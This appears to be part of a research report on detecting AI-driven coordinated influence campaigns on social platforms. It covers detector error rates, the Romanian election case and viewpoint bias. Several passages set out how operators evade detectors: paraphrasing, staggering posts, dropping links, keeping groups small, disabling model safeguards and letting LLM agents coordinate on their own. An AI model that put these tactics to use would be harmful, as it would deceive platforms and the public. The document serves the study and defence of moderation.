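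Invisible characters in a genuine user's text can also trigger a detector. When Shill and Nandi inserted zero-width characters into human texts, the likelihood detector flagged 98 per cent of the texts and Binoculars flagged 62 per cent. A user might pick up such characters by copying text from another program. Removing them brought the likelihood detector's false positive rate back to 1 per cent, so a platform that knows to look for them can easily avoid this error.

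In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that detectors flagged more than 60 per cent of English essays by non-native speakers, a result that still shapes the debate. The figure doesn't describe current detectors, but the difference between Wikipedia and news passages shows that a low average false positive rate can still hide a group with a high one.

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, tested detectors on single posts from Reddit and Telegram. They collected 73,521 real messages in 17 languages and had two language models imitate the people who wrote them. Existing detectors had a ROC-AUC between 0.60 and 0.70. A detector trained on this kind of imitation reached 0.97 on new messages from the same collection, but only 0.71 on posts from real Twitter bots that had revealed themselves to be bots.

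A ROC-AUC of 0.71 is too low to justify removing posts. If the scores of human and AI posts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of human posts would catch only about 6 per cent of AI posts.

Longer texts are easier to classify correctly. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-positive rates for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on university application essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. The rates depended on what counted as a detection. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident results and counted essays labelled "mixed" as AI use.

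All these figures are for detecting AI authorship, which isn't the same as misuse. If 2,000 of the 10,000 genuine residents used a language model to translate or tidy their comments, only 2.4 per cent of the comments flagged by a perfect detector of AI-written text would be deceptive.

### What platforms report in Europe

Classifiers that look for rule-breaking have better published figures, partly because the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation (European Commission, *DSA brings transparency*). The first reports on a common template were due in late February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). The figures cover all kinds of forbidden content, so they are only a rough guide to how well a platform would identify AI misuse.

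TikTok reported 112 million removals in the EU for the second half of 2025. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, automated systems handled 93.8 per cent of the violating content without prior human review, and later checks confirmed 97.6 per cent of those decisions. If these shares apply to all 112 million removals, the systems made about 105 million of them and got about 2.5 million wrong.

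The 97.6 per cent is a precision, not a false-positive rate. Calculating the false-positive rate also requires the number of acceptable items TikTok left alone. If that number were ten billion, 2.5 million mistakes would be a rate of 0.025 per cent. The 97.6 per cent would also be too high if it excluded mistakes that nobody appealed.

Independent dispute bodies disagree with platforms much more often. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other major platforms, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the disputes they resolved. This doesn't contradict TikTok's figure, since people with a strong case are more likely to bring a dispute. Some of the overturned decisions may also not have been false positives, since Appeals Centre Europe, according to its *Transparency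 Report* (2026), also hears complaints about harmful content that a platform has left up.

Language models used as classifiers may also err in different directions. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of older models in which GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 chat model labelled too many posts abusive, while Flan-T5 labelled too few. The researchers who ran the comparison attributed the excess to safety training. A platform that switches models could therefore start removing more acceptable posts without changing its rules.

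### Genuine groups that look coordinated

Distribution metrics avoid false positives caused by writing style, but they can flag genuine users who act together. K-pop fans, for example, posted more than six billion tweets in 2019, including 100 million about a single awards show, according to Graphika's *Don't Blame It on the Bots*. They also campaigned together to get Twitter to restore a singer's account. A detector that looks for many similar posts at the same time would easily flag these fans, even though they were posting by choice.

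Graphika also describes a test in which a bot detector classified about half the members of the US Congress and 18 per cent of Reuters journalists as bots. Politicians and reporters post often and share many links, so the false-positive rate for these groups can be far higher than for the average user.

People may also repeat a message as a joke. In 2020 and 2021, accounts with similar names posted mushroom emojis across Reddit, and many users assumed they were bots. Graham and Carlon (2026), in *On the Internet no-one knows you’re not a bot*, call such repetitive posting "botting", whether it is manual, partly automated or fully automated. They studied 9,728 mushroom comments and 155 of the accounts, and concluded that most of the activity came from people imitating one another. The most popular target was a forum set up to oppose the mushrooms, where users often upvoted the posts.

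An exact-copy counter would treat the 9,728 comments as one large campaign. Graham and Carlon found that 83.2 per cent of the accounts had posted ten or fewer mushrooms and only 8.4 per cent had posted more than 20. A rule that flagged only accounts with more than 20 copies would catch about 13 of the 155, but it would also miss an operator who used each account only a few times.

Self-promotion can look automated too. *Acting like a bot as a defiance of platform power* (Matamoros-Fernández, Bartolo and Alpert, 2024) studied how people shared YouTube videos on Twitter early in the COVID-19 pandemic and found YouTubers whose behaviour was "bot like". Someone who posts the same link to a new video twenty times may not be trying to deceive anyone.

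Wrongly flagging protesters can do more damage, because it may silence a campaign when its timing matters most. Giglietto and colleagues see distinguishing activism from manipulation as a central problem for these detectors, and criticise platforms for revealing too little about how they enforce their rules. The research overview *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* describes how the same features of social media helped people coordinate both the 2022 protests against China's COVID restrictions and efforts to suppress them. A co-action network might find both groups, but an analyst would have to read their posts to tell them apart.

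Some campaigns fall between genuine activity and misuse. *How cyborg propaganda reshapes collective action* (2026) discusses political campaigns in which real people post messages that AI helps to produce and coordinate. If 500 supporters each approve a comment written by a campaign's software, the accounts and opinions are genuine, but the wording and timing are not spontaneous. Flagging these supporters is a false positive if the platform forbids only deception about who is speaking, but not if it also forbids coordination.

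News publishers can also be flagged wrongly. A company that owns twelve local papers may post the same story to all twelve Facebook pages from one computer. Timing, links and login records would correctly show that the pages share an operator, but that isn't misuse if the papers openly name their owner. A platform could let publishers declare their pages, much as mail administrators keep a list of wanted bulk senders, but it would have to check the declarations because propagandists could make them too.

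News aggregators look coordinated because they follow the same sources. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. Half of all forwarded messages appeared within about two hours of the original, and one in ten within about two minutes. Nobody knows which of these channels were secretly coordinated, but a rule that flagged every forward within two minutes would flag a lot of ordinary news-sharing.

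A crisis makes chance coincidences much more common. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Israel and Iran, the channels posted ten times as many messages about the region as on a typical day that summer. If two unconnected channels each go from five posts a day to fifty, their expected number of two-minute coincidences rises a hundredfold, from 0.035 a day to 3.5, by the calculation used for synchrony. A threshold set in a quiet month would therefore flag many more channels during a crisis, when people most need news.

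Facebook's SynchroTrap shows that a distribution metric can still have a very low false-positive rate. It flagged roughly two million accounts in August 2013, and the precision that Facebook's staff measured in samples implies that about 9,000 of them were innocent. That is fewer than one in 100,000 of Facebook's users, who then numbered more than a billion, although the system achieved this partly by ignoring small groups.

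### Activity and text compared on Reddit

Researchers rarely test a distribution metric and a content classifier on the same people. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) tested both on 12,064 Reddit users active between 2015 and 2018. Reddit had linked 99 of these users, whom the paper calls trolls, to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran covert propaganda accounts.

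The activity model estimates how likely each user is to take each of six actions next in 12 situations, such as after receiving a reply. The user can start a thread, comment on one, wait, or reply to a comment by agreeing, disagreeing or doing neither. This gives 72 probabilities per user, and a classifier learns which are typical of trolls. The text model averages embeddings of what each user wrote.

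Half of the trolls mostly started new threads, and nearly a third mostly commented on other people's. Few replied to comments as often as ordinary users did. The trolls were also about twice as likely as ordinary users to post again within a minute.

With full histories, the best activity model had an F1 score of 94.9 per cent, averaged over trolls and genuine users, compared with 91.2 per cent for the text model. The results for each user's first ten actions are more detailed and include a simpler model that used only the type of each action and the rough time between actions.

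| Model | Genuine users wrongly flagged | Trolls caught | Precision in the test | Precision if one account in 1,000 is a troll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best activity model | 8.5% | 88.8% | 91% | 1.0% |
| Action types and time gaps only | 10.7% | 90.3% | 89% | 0.8% |
| Text | 17.3% | 81.7% | 82% | 0.5% |

The test precision is high because every test used equal numbers of trolls and genuine users. The last column applies the same error rates to a network where trolls are rare. Among one million accounts with 1,000 trolls, the best activity model would catch 888 trolls and wrongly flag about 85,000 genuine users. Even in the study's own population, where one user in 122 was a troll, it would flag about 88 trolls and 1,020 genuine users, a precision of 8 per cent. Using full histories would raise precision to only about 2 per cent at one troll in 1,000 accounts, if an F1 of 94.9 per cent means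 that the model misses about 5 per cent of trolls and flags about 5 per cent of genuine users.

The comparison between the models is more useful than any of the scores. In this test, the model that judged accounts by activity flagged roughly half as many genuine users as the text model and caught more trolls, so an account it flagged was about twice as likely to be a troll.

The best activity model depends on content, because another language model has to classify each reply as agreeing or disagreeing. The simpler model did almost as well without using any text, so it is better evidence for distribution metrics. The data may have favoured activity models, because Reddit may have found these trolls through their unusual behaviour, and all the accounts date from before operators had modern language models. Three trolls that mostly replied to other people, as ordinary users do, repeatedly escaped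 detection.

Schneider and colleagues recommend combining activity with text and sending uncertain cases to analysts instead of acting on them automatically.

### Matching the consequence to the error

A list with a precision of 8 per cent would be a terrible basis for closing accounts, but it could be a good place to start an investigation, since accounts on it are about 80 times as likely to belong to the operator as accounts chosen at random. Whether a platform should act depends on how much harm the action does to a genuine user (*h*) and how much good it does against a fake account (*g*). Acting does more good than harm if the chance of misuse is above:

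*h* / (*h* + *g*)

The values are a matter of judgement. The ones below are only an illustration.

| Action | Harm to a genuine user, if the benefit against a fake account is 1 | Chance of misuse needed |
|---|---|---|
| Send the account to a reviewer | 0.05 | 5% |
| Delay its posts for an hour | 0.5 | 33% |
| Remove the account | 20 | 95% |

On these values, the single signal with 8 per cent precision would justify only a review, and so would two signals that often err together, which have 21 per cent precision. Two independent signals, with 89 per cent precision, would justify a delay but not removal. The values should also change with the circumstances, because delaying breaking news does more harm than delaying a recipe.

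Checking 10,890 flagged accounts at five minutes each would take one person about 23 working weeks, and reviewers also make mistakes. If they confirmed 90 per cent of the operator's accounts and wrongly confirmed 5 per cent of genuine ones, they would approve action against 810 fake accounts and about 500 genuine ones. That is a precision of 62 per cent, which is still too low to justify removing accounts. A reviewer who sees only the pattern that triggered the flag is especially likely to repeat the detector's mistake, so a platform should also provide other evidence, such as the account's history before the suspicious activity.

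Milder penalties can be harder to correct because people may not notice them. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe accepted disputes about suspended accounts and removed posts, pages and groups, but its list didn't include slowed posts. A platform that delays posts automatically should therefore tell users and let them object. Otherwise it will receive few complaints and may conclude that it makes few mistakes.

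Romania's Constitutional Court went much further in December 2024 and annulled a presidential election after the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu had won the first round with nearly 23 per cent of the vote. *Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next* cites an intelligence file describing 25,000 pro-Georgescu TikTok accounts that became highly active two weeks before the vote, nearly 800 of them dating from 2016. VSquare reports that TikTok deleted a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that had promoted Georgescu and a far-right party. This is good evidence that accounts were fake, but it doesn't show who paid for them. The court blamed "state actors", which other Romanian authorities identified as Russia, according to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis*. Two weeks later, Cenusa (2024),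 in *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals*, reported tax-authority evidence that the governing National Liberal Party had funded the TikTok campaign to hurt a rival. In September 2025, prosecutors described a Russian-linked operation with more than 2,000 Facebook pages, which strengthened the case against Russia. But Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania's Annulled Election* points out that neither the prosecutors nor the court showed how the interference had changed votes. On 27 November 2026, President Nicușor Dan gave undeclared campaign spending as the reason for the annulment, according to Popescu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan*. He later clarified that the decision wasn't based directly on Russian interference, but said this didn't rule out Russian attempts to manipulate the election, according to ACTMedia's *Decision to annul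 elections was not based directly on Russian interference* (2026).

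## Evasion: what operators can hide, and at what cost

A platform can spare more genuine accounts by raising the threshold at which it flags anyone, but operators then have more room to work below it. One defence of distribution metrics is that this room will never be large enough, because a campaign can't succeed without spreading:

1. An operator wants to influence many people.
2. That takes many posts or many viewers.
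3. The platform has a record of every post and every view.
4. The platform therefore holds evidence of any campaign large enough to matter.

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) supports the second step, arguing that manipulation needs large, coordinated efforts to reach a significant audience. Guo and colleagues make a similar point about ratings, that an attack on a number a platform monitors can succeed only by changing that number.

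The first step has exceptions. The Iranian operators who invented seven journalists had to convince only about a dozen outlets to reach those outlets' real readers.

The second step is true of a whole campaign but not of any particular week. Suppose each of the fifty power-line accounts comments once a week for six months. The operator publishes 1,300 comments in total, but only about seven a day. If 10,000 genuine residents also comment once a week, those seven are among more than 1,400 comments posted each day.

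A record of a post doesn't show who is behind it. Operators can make their accounts especially hard to link by using each one only once, but then every post requires a new account. Genuine people can also hide a campaign by joining it. If a real residents' association agrees with a campaign's fake comments and repeats them, most of the copies will come from people who have deceived nobody.

A large campaign leaves records, but the platform can use them to find the campaign only if the operator's accounts behave differently enough from everyone else's.

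### How different is different enough?

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, calculate when a hidden group becomes impossible to find. They look at pairs of accounts that acted on the same items, such as a link or a hashtag, and measure how close together in time the two accounts acted. They then estimate the probability *p* that chance would bring the actions at least that close, and give the pair a score:

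score = −ln *p* − 1

Unconnected pairs score zero on average. A pair with a *p* of 0.05 scores about 2, and one with a *p* of 0.001 scores about 5.9. A campaign's signal strength is the average score of all the pairs within it.

For a small group of *k* accounts among *n*, no method is reliable if the signal is weaker than about:

√(2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1))

For a group of 50 accounts among 10,000, the threshold is a signal of 0.47. Below that level, any test's chance of a false alarm and its chance of missing the group add up to at least 34 per cent. Methods that a computer can run in a reasonable time need a signal of about 2. Between the two levels, a search through every possible group of 50 might succeed, but there are about 10¹³⁵ such groups.

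| Operator's accounts among 10,000 | No method is reliable below | Fast methods work above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.95 | 25 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The table supports the claim that spread gets harder to hide as an operator adds accounts, which is weaker than the claim that it can't be hidden. An operator with 500 accounts has to make them behave almost exactly like unrelated accounts, while one with five can be much less careful. Keeping the group small makes it easier to hide but leaves the operator with fewer voices.

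These limits assume that every pair of accounts has some item in common and that all the operator's accounts behave alike, but real campaigns are less uniform. In theory, a platform can detect weaker signals by combining several independent kinds of action, such as reposts and hashtags. Four equally informative kinds would halve the required signal. In practice, Iannucci and colleagues gained less than this because accounts in the same campaign did different things.

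The theory was tested on 26 known influence operations. Where it predicted that a group would be easy to find, the main detection method had a median F1 score of between 0.39 and 0.48, depending on how chance was modelled. The median was at most 0.04 where the theory predicted that detection would be hard or impossible. In those cases the method returned the wrong group, even though that group was usually more tightly connected than chance would predict.

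The best results came from the crudest models of chance, which flag even ordinary daily routines as suspicious. Iannucci and colleagues take this as a sign that the accounts in these 26 operations weren't imitating the timing of genuine users. Platforms may have caught them for that reason. If so, tests on known operations overstate how well detectors would work against operators who hide.

### The TeleTwin experiment

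Researchers can avoid that bias by creating the campaigns themselves. Antonakaki and Ioannidis did this in October 2026 with the Telegram messages they had collected for *TeleTwin*. Without posting anything on Telegram, they added invented channels to data from up to 195 real ones, so they knew which channels belonged to each campaign.

Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel, in the style of a real channel and in response to that day's headlines. It mixed in posts that pushed the campaign's message, usually four a day. All the messages were fictional. Some were about invented organisations, such as a relief group said to be diverting aid convoys, and others were vague rumours without distinctive names.

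The researchers varied how the channels worded the message, when they posted it and whether they included a link. They also compared a calm fortnight in July 2025 with the first two weeks of the war between Israel and Iran. This gave 20 kinds of campaign, and they generated each one three times.

Five detectors then looked for pairs of channels with matching posts:

- **Identical text** counted the same text on two channels within an hour.
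- **Shared links** counted the same link within an hour.
- **Synchrony** counted posts in the same two-minute slots, allowing for how active the channels were.
- **Similar wording** counted posts with overlapping words and phrases within six hours.
- **Similar meaning** counted posts with similar embeddings within six hours, using a model that can match Russian with English.

Raw counts would be misleading for every detector except synchrony, which already allows for activity. Two news channels with 2,000 posts each might have 100 matches just because they cover the same events, while two campaign channels with 200 posts each might have 40. Antonakaki and Ioannidis divide the number of matches by the square root of the product of the two channels' post counts, which gives 0.05 for the news channels and 0.2 for the campaign channels. A channel's final score is the sum of its five strongest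 links.

The table gives the ROC-AUC for some of the campaigns. Each had ten channels unless the table says otherwise.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Synchrony | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, posted within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases, posted within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
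| The same, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| The same, with only five channels and no link | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Half in Russian and half in English, over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased vague rumours, over six hours | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| The same, but once a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

Identical-text detection was perfect against copied posts but no better than guessing against paraphrases. Across all 20 campaigns, synchrony scored 0.95 to 0.97 when the channels posted within five minutes of each other and 0.42 to 0.54 when they spread their posts over six hours. Similar-wording detection still worked fairly well against paraphrases but did much worse against small campaigns.

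Detection based on similar meaning found every campaign that posted its message four times a day. For each campaign, at least 87 per cent of the top-ranked suspect channels belonged to it. Neither switching languages nor the heavy volume of war news helped the operator avoid detection.

When campaign channels posted once a day, only one of the ten top suspects was a campaign channel, although the ROC-AUC against the paraphrased rumours was still 0.94. When each channel also retold the rumour in its own style, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.87 and the top ten usually contained no campaign channels. The top ten can be mostly genuine channels even at a ROC-AUC of 0.94, because a genuine channel still outranks a campaign channel 6 per cent of the time. With 195 genuine channels, about 12 outrank each campaign channel on average, which is enough to fill the top ten.

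An operator loses almost nothing by paraphrasing, but delaying posts or dropping links can defeat the purpose of a campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis say that operators lose nothing by any of the three. However, a campaign meant to bring visitors to a website needs links, and one meant to dominate the discussion of a breaking story can't wait six hours. The loss is clearest when the operator limits each channel to one post a day. Ten channels then publish the message 140 times in two weeks instead of 560, so the operator escapes detection by giving up three quarters of its posts.

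### Why evasion favours detectors that read

Synchrony, the only content-blind detector of the five, failed as soon as the channels stopped posting together. The detector that kept working compares what posts mean, so an analyst who follows this evidence will move from content-blind metrics towards ones that depend on a model to interpret each post.

Such a detector treats opinions more or less evenly depending on the model, and its mistakes on the quietest *TeleTwin* campaigns affected some political groups more than others.

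Evasion causes the most trouble for people trying to detect misuse from outside the platforms. All five detectors used public posts because the researchers had no other data. Rewording a post doesn't change the login and device records that a platform keeps. *TeleTwin* therefore shows that operators can evade the content-blind metrics available to outsiders, but it doesn't test the metrics Facebook used for SynchroTrap.

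The perfect scores for similar meaning have limits too. The detector compared posts up to six hours apart, and no campaign took longer than that to spread a message, so the scores don't measure how well it detects slower repetition. The invented channels had only two weeks of history, while real operators often use older accounts. The invented channels' ordinary posts responded mainly to headlines from Russian state media, which may have made them less varied than a real channel's.

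### When everyone else uses AI too

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran the experiment in a simulation of Telegram. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, acted as 100 channels based on real ones, while 20 official and state-media channels repeated their real posts. The researchers added campaigns written by the same model.

None of the five detectors could separate the campaigns from the other channels. The similar-meaning detector, which had detected the same paraphrased messages perfectly in the real data, had a ROC-AUC between 0.57 and 0.61. With a threshold low enough to catch 80 per cent of the campaign channels, it also flagged between 62 and 72 of the 120 others.

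One reason was that the campaign channels now published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten, which cut the campaign's message from 29 per cent of their output to 8 per cent. The main reason was that the other simulated channels already looked like one large campaign, because they all reacted to the same news in the same model's style. Even without any campaign, the typical simulated channel had a similarity score of 6.1, compared with 0.14 for the real ones.

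Some ordinary channels also picked up the message. When they could see the campaign's posts, 10 to 15 of them repeated its claims in their own words within a day, and when they couldn't, none did. In the paraphrase tests, the detector wrongly flagged roughly 65 ordinary channels, 11 of which had repeated the message. It had misclassified some of the campaign's audience as part of the campaign, and genuine supporters create this difficulty for the claim that spread can't be hidden.

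A real network wouldn't be this uniform, since people use different models and many still write for themselves. But the experiment shows how detection could get worse without operators doing anything new. If more genuine users let models write their posts, similarity of meaning will become weaker evidence that two accounts are connected.

### Signals that are harder to fake

Some researchers look for patterns that an operator can't remove with one simple change. *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* replaces the usual time window with regular statistical patterns in how quickly and how often pages share links. The study used 11.2 million posts from 16,169 popular English-language pages that had mentioned leading American politicians. These pages accounted for more than 91 per cent of engagement with such posts.

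A page can evade a detector that uses a fixed time window by waiting a little longer before sharing. It is harder to evade a detector based on how the speed and frequency of sharing normally vary, because the delays themselves may form an unusual pattern. Researchers can also recalibrate this method for other platforms and periods. However, its data come from large, established pages, so it offers less guidance on detecting fifty new accounts that comment once a week.

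An operator may also hide one signal but reveal another. Luceri and colleagues found a group of TikTok accounts that never used hashtags, possibly to avoid TikTok's moderation systems. But the accounts promoted the same website and posted within five minutes of one another. Leaving out hashtags probably also reduced their audience.

Guo and colleagues tested whether their method for ratings could detect an attack that left a product's average unchanged, as replacing two three-star ratings with a one-star and a five-star rating would. A version of the method that used only averages did no better than guessing. Two versions that compared the whole spread of ratings had ROC-AUCs of 0.91 and 0.97. Few sellers would pay for fake reviews that don't raise their average, so the test is better evidence of the method's sensitivity than of how well it would detect real fraud.

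In a more realistic mixture, some attackers distorted the ratings and others repeatedly acted together. The better of two detectors scored 0.75 alone, and a simple combination of both scored 0.87. An attacker who avoids one detector may still trigger the other.

Another approach is to train a detector against simulated operators that adapt. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) describes a system in which these operators choose the emotion, type and timing of each post. The detector receives the posts one by one and can flag the account, clear it or wait for more evidence. The two sides train in turn, and the operators that fool the most detectors become the hardest training cases for the final detector. This prepares it for tricks that arise in the simulation, but a real operator has other options, such as hiring people.

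### AI agents that coordinate without instructions

An operator may not have to plan the coordination. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network of 50 AI agents. Ten had the goal of promoting a political candidate and a hashtag, but no instructions on how to coordinate. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of whom leaned towards the campaign's views.

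The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also met every five rounds to review their results and agree on a strategy. The researchers ran three 50-round simulations for each condition.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
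| Share of the campaign agents' reposts that came from one another | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of their posts' meaning | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Reposts by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

Even the agents that knew only their goal mostly reposted one another. If they had chosen accounts at random, about 18 per cent of their reposts would have come from the other nine. Simply knowing their teammates' names produced most of the further increase in coordination. One agent said it reposted a message because several teammates had already engaged with it.

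An investigator looking for a human's posting schedule or written orders might therefore find neither. But the agents repeated one another and reposted the same things far more than the ordinary agents did, which is the behaviour co-action networks are used to detect. The more organised the agents were, the more conspicuous they became.

That result depends on the agents' instructions, because Orlando and colleagues asked them to spread a message, not to avoid detection. The comparison also exaggerates how much of the similarity comes from coordination. Ten agents promoting one candidate will write similar posts even if they ignore one another, while the ordinary agents had opposing political views.

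### What paraphrasing does to content classifiers

Paraphrasing helps operators evade both content classifiers and content-neutral metrics. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase posts that had circulated as copies in two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about COVID-19. The paraphrases' vocabulary was 44 per cent more varied, while their similarity in meaning fell by only about 7 per cent.

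The researchers then gave both versions of the election posts to five detectors of AI-written text.

| Detector | AI paraphrases caught | Human-written posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 62% | 50% |
| GLTR | 53% | 51% |
| OpenAI's detector | 45% | 36% |
| PPL | 30% | 3% |
| RoBERTa-MPU | 5% | 1% |

MAGE caught the most paraphrases but also flagged half of the human posts. PPL was more useful, since it flagged AI paraphrases about nine times as often as human posts, but it missed 70 per cent of the paraphrases. The detectors and the model are old by now, so the exact figures matter less than the tradeoff a platform faces between missing most of the campaign and flagging many human posts.

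Paraphrasing didn't seem to make the message less persuasive. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, people who had seen exact copies were less willing to share such a post than people who had seen unrelated posts. Those who had seen paraphrases showed no clear drop, and they also thought more people agreed with the campaign's general claim. The differences between the copy and paraphrase groups were not statistically significant. An operator therefore loses little by paraphrasing and may even gain.

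More recent detectors have also lost accuracy when AI text was altered. *ARB* (2026) cites a test by Mady and colleagues, published the same year, of detectors that were almost perfect on ChatGPT's original answers. Once the answers had been translated, summarised or paraphrased, the detectors' accuracy, averaged over human and AI texts, fell by 12 to 13 percentage points. A detector that started at 99 per cent would then be right about 86 per cent of the time, which is far better than guessing but not nearly accurate enough for a network where misuse is rare.

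Developers can train detectors to withstand paraphrasing. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026) cites RADAR, which was trained on paraphrased text and was reportedly more than 31 per cent more accurate than earlier methods. But in Shill and Nandi's test, RADAR flagged most of the 50-word human texts as AI-generated. A platform that chose it for its resistance to paraphrasing could accuse most people who write short comments of using AI.

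Text from newer models can still be detectable. In *TeleTwin*, a simple classifier using sequences of letters distinguished simulated posts from real ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.96. But that classifier was trained on one particular model's writing, and a detector that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained on imitations of real users did much worse on posts from other bots. An operator who switches models may therefore force a platform to collect new examples and retrain its detector.

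Under one proposed defence, the company that runs a model would store everything it writes and check whether a suspicious text closely matches a stored one in meaning, regardless of style. This could catch paraphrases, but not those of an operator who runs an open model on private machines.

### Campaigns run by AI agents in 2026

In September 2026, *The New York Times* reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used open Chinese models to build hundreds of AI agents (republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, 2026). The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts and coordinated their messages. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this. American officials traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to governments and two Israeli ones to private companies.

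The officials and researchers who spoke to the newspaper called the campaigns crude, and American intelligence and the technology companies noticed them. But the Iranian accounts, which were active in the first half of the year, had gained nearly 80,000 followers. They posed as ordinary Americans in big cities and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. Crude campaigns can evidently last long enough to attract followers, although the count doesn't show how many were genuine or changed their minds.

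Maor Sellek, co-founder of IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, said that it bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to AI agents, but that only about 1,000 worked, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation. At that rate, each working account costs about ten times the purchase price. Sellek also said that the agents' comments did little to boost engagement.

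These figures come from IntelEye, which has a reason to play down what it did. The company says it was conducting defensive research and doesn't run influence campaigns. An American security official described thousands of accounts that responded to discussions of Israel's coming election. The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, so a search for one side's arguments would have found only part of the network.

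In an August report, Meta identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns that used AI, but it gave no details. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta found the accounts through their timing, login records or posts. The cases also don't show how often such campaigns escape detection, because the reports include only the ones that were caught.

*Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* (Murero, November 2026), a review of research on the first three years of widely available generative AI, found much stronger evidence for AI-written content and partly automated coordination than for fully autonomous campaigns. The newspaper's sources describe more autonomous campaigns, in which agents handled every stage from opening accounts to coordinating posts. But people still chose the targets and removed the safeguards, and at IntelEye they bought the accounts. A seller of 10,000 accounts may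 therefore have better evidence of the operator's identity than the agents' posts provide.

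## Viewpoint neutrality: whose accounts are wrongly flagged

A platform that lowers its threshold to catch careful operators will also flag more genuine accounts, and most of them may come from one side of a debate. The residents' association with its template message showed that this can happen even if the rule ignores opinions, so someone has to measure whose accounts are wrongly flagged.

### How to test for unequal errors

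The basic test works like this:

1. Fix the rule and its threshold.
2. Collect accounts that are known to be genuine from evidence the detector doesn't use.
3. Sort them into groups, for example by opinion or language.
4. For each group, divide the number of accounts the detector flags by the number tested.

This gives a false-positive rate for each group. The simplest measure of unequal errors is the gap between the highest rate and the lowest.

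Wrongful flags should be compared as a rate within each group, because groups differ in size. Suppose a detector flags 60 of 3,000 genuine opponents of the power line and 20 of 1,000 genuine supporters. It has flagged three times as many opponents, but the rate is 2 per cent for both groups.

### The TeleTwin results by political group

Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran this test on the real Telegram channels in *TeleTwin*, which they had sorted by political perspective. For each campaign, they set the threshold to catch 80 per cent of the invented channels. When those channels pushed their message four times a day, the similar-meaning detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3 per cent of the real channels.

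In the hardest campaign to find, each channel retold a vague rumour in its own style once a day. To catch 80 per cent of these channels, Antonakaki and Ioannidis had to set the similar-meaning detector's threshold so low that it also flagged 16.6 per cent of the real channels. The table shows how these errors were distributed, alongside results for the similar-wording detector during the first two weeks of the war between Israel and Iran. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

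| Real channels | Flagged by similar meaning, quiet campaign | Flagged by similar wording, wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% | – |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% | 56% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% | – |
| Pro-Russian | 16% | – |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% | 8% |
| Israeli | 0% | 62.5% |

Israeli channels did best under one detector and worst under the other. The detectors ran on different campaigns in different weeks, so the table doesn't show that either has a fixed bias for or against Israel.

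The sample also included only eight Israeli channels, so 62.5 per cent means five channels. The 95 per cent confidence interval for five out of eight runs from 31 to 86 per cent. For none out of eight, it runs from zero to 32 per cent, so the similar-meaning detector's true rate for Israeli channels could be as high as the rate measured for alternative-geopolitics channels. The evidence that errors fell unevenly across groups is stronger than the evidence about any one small group.

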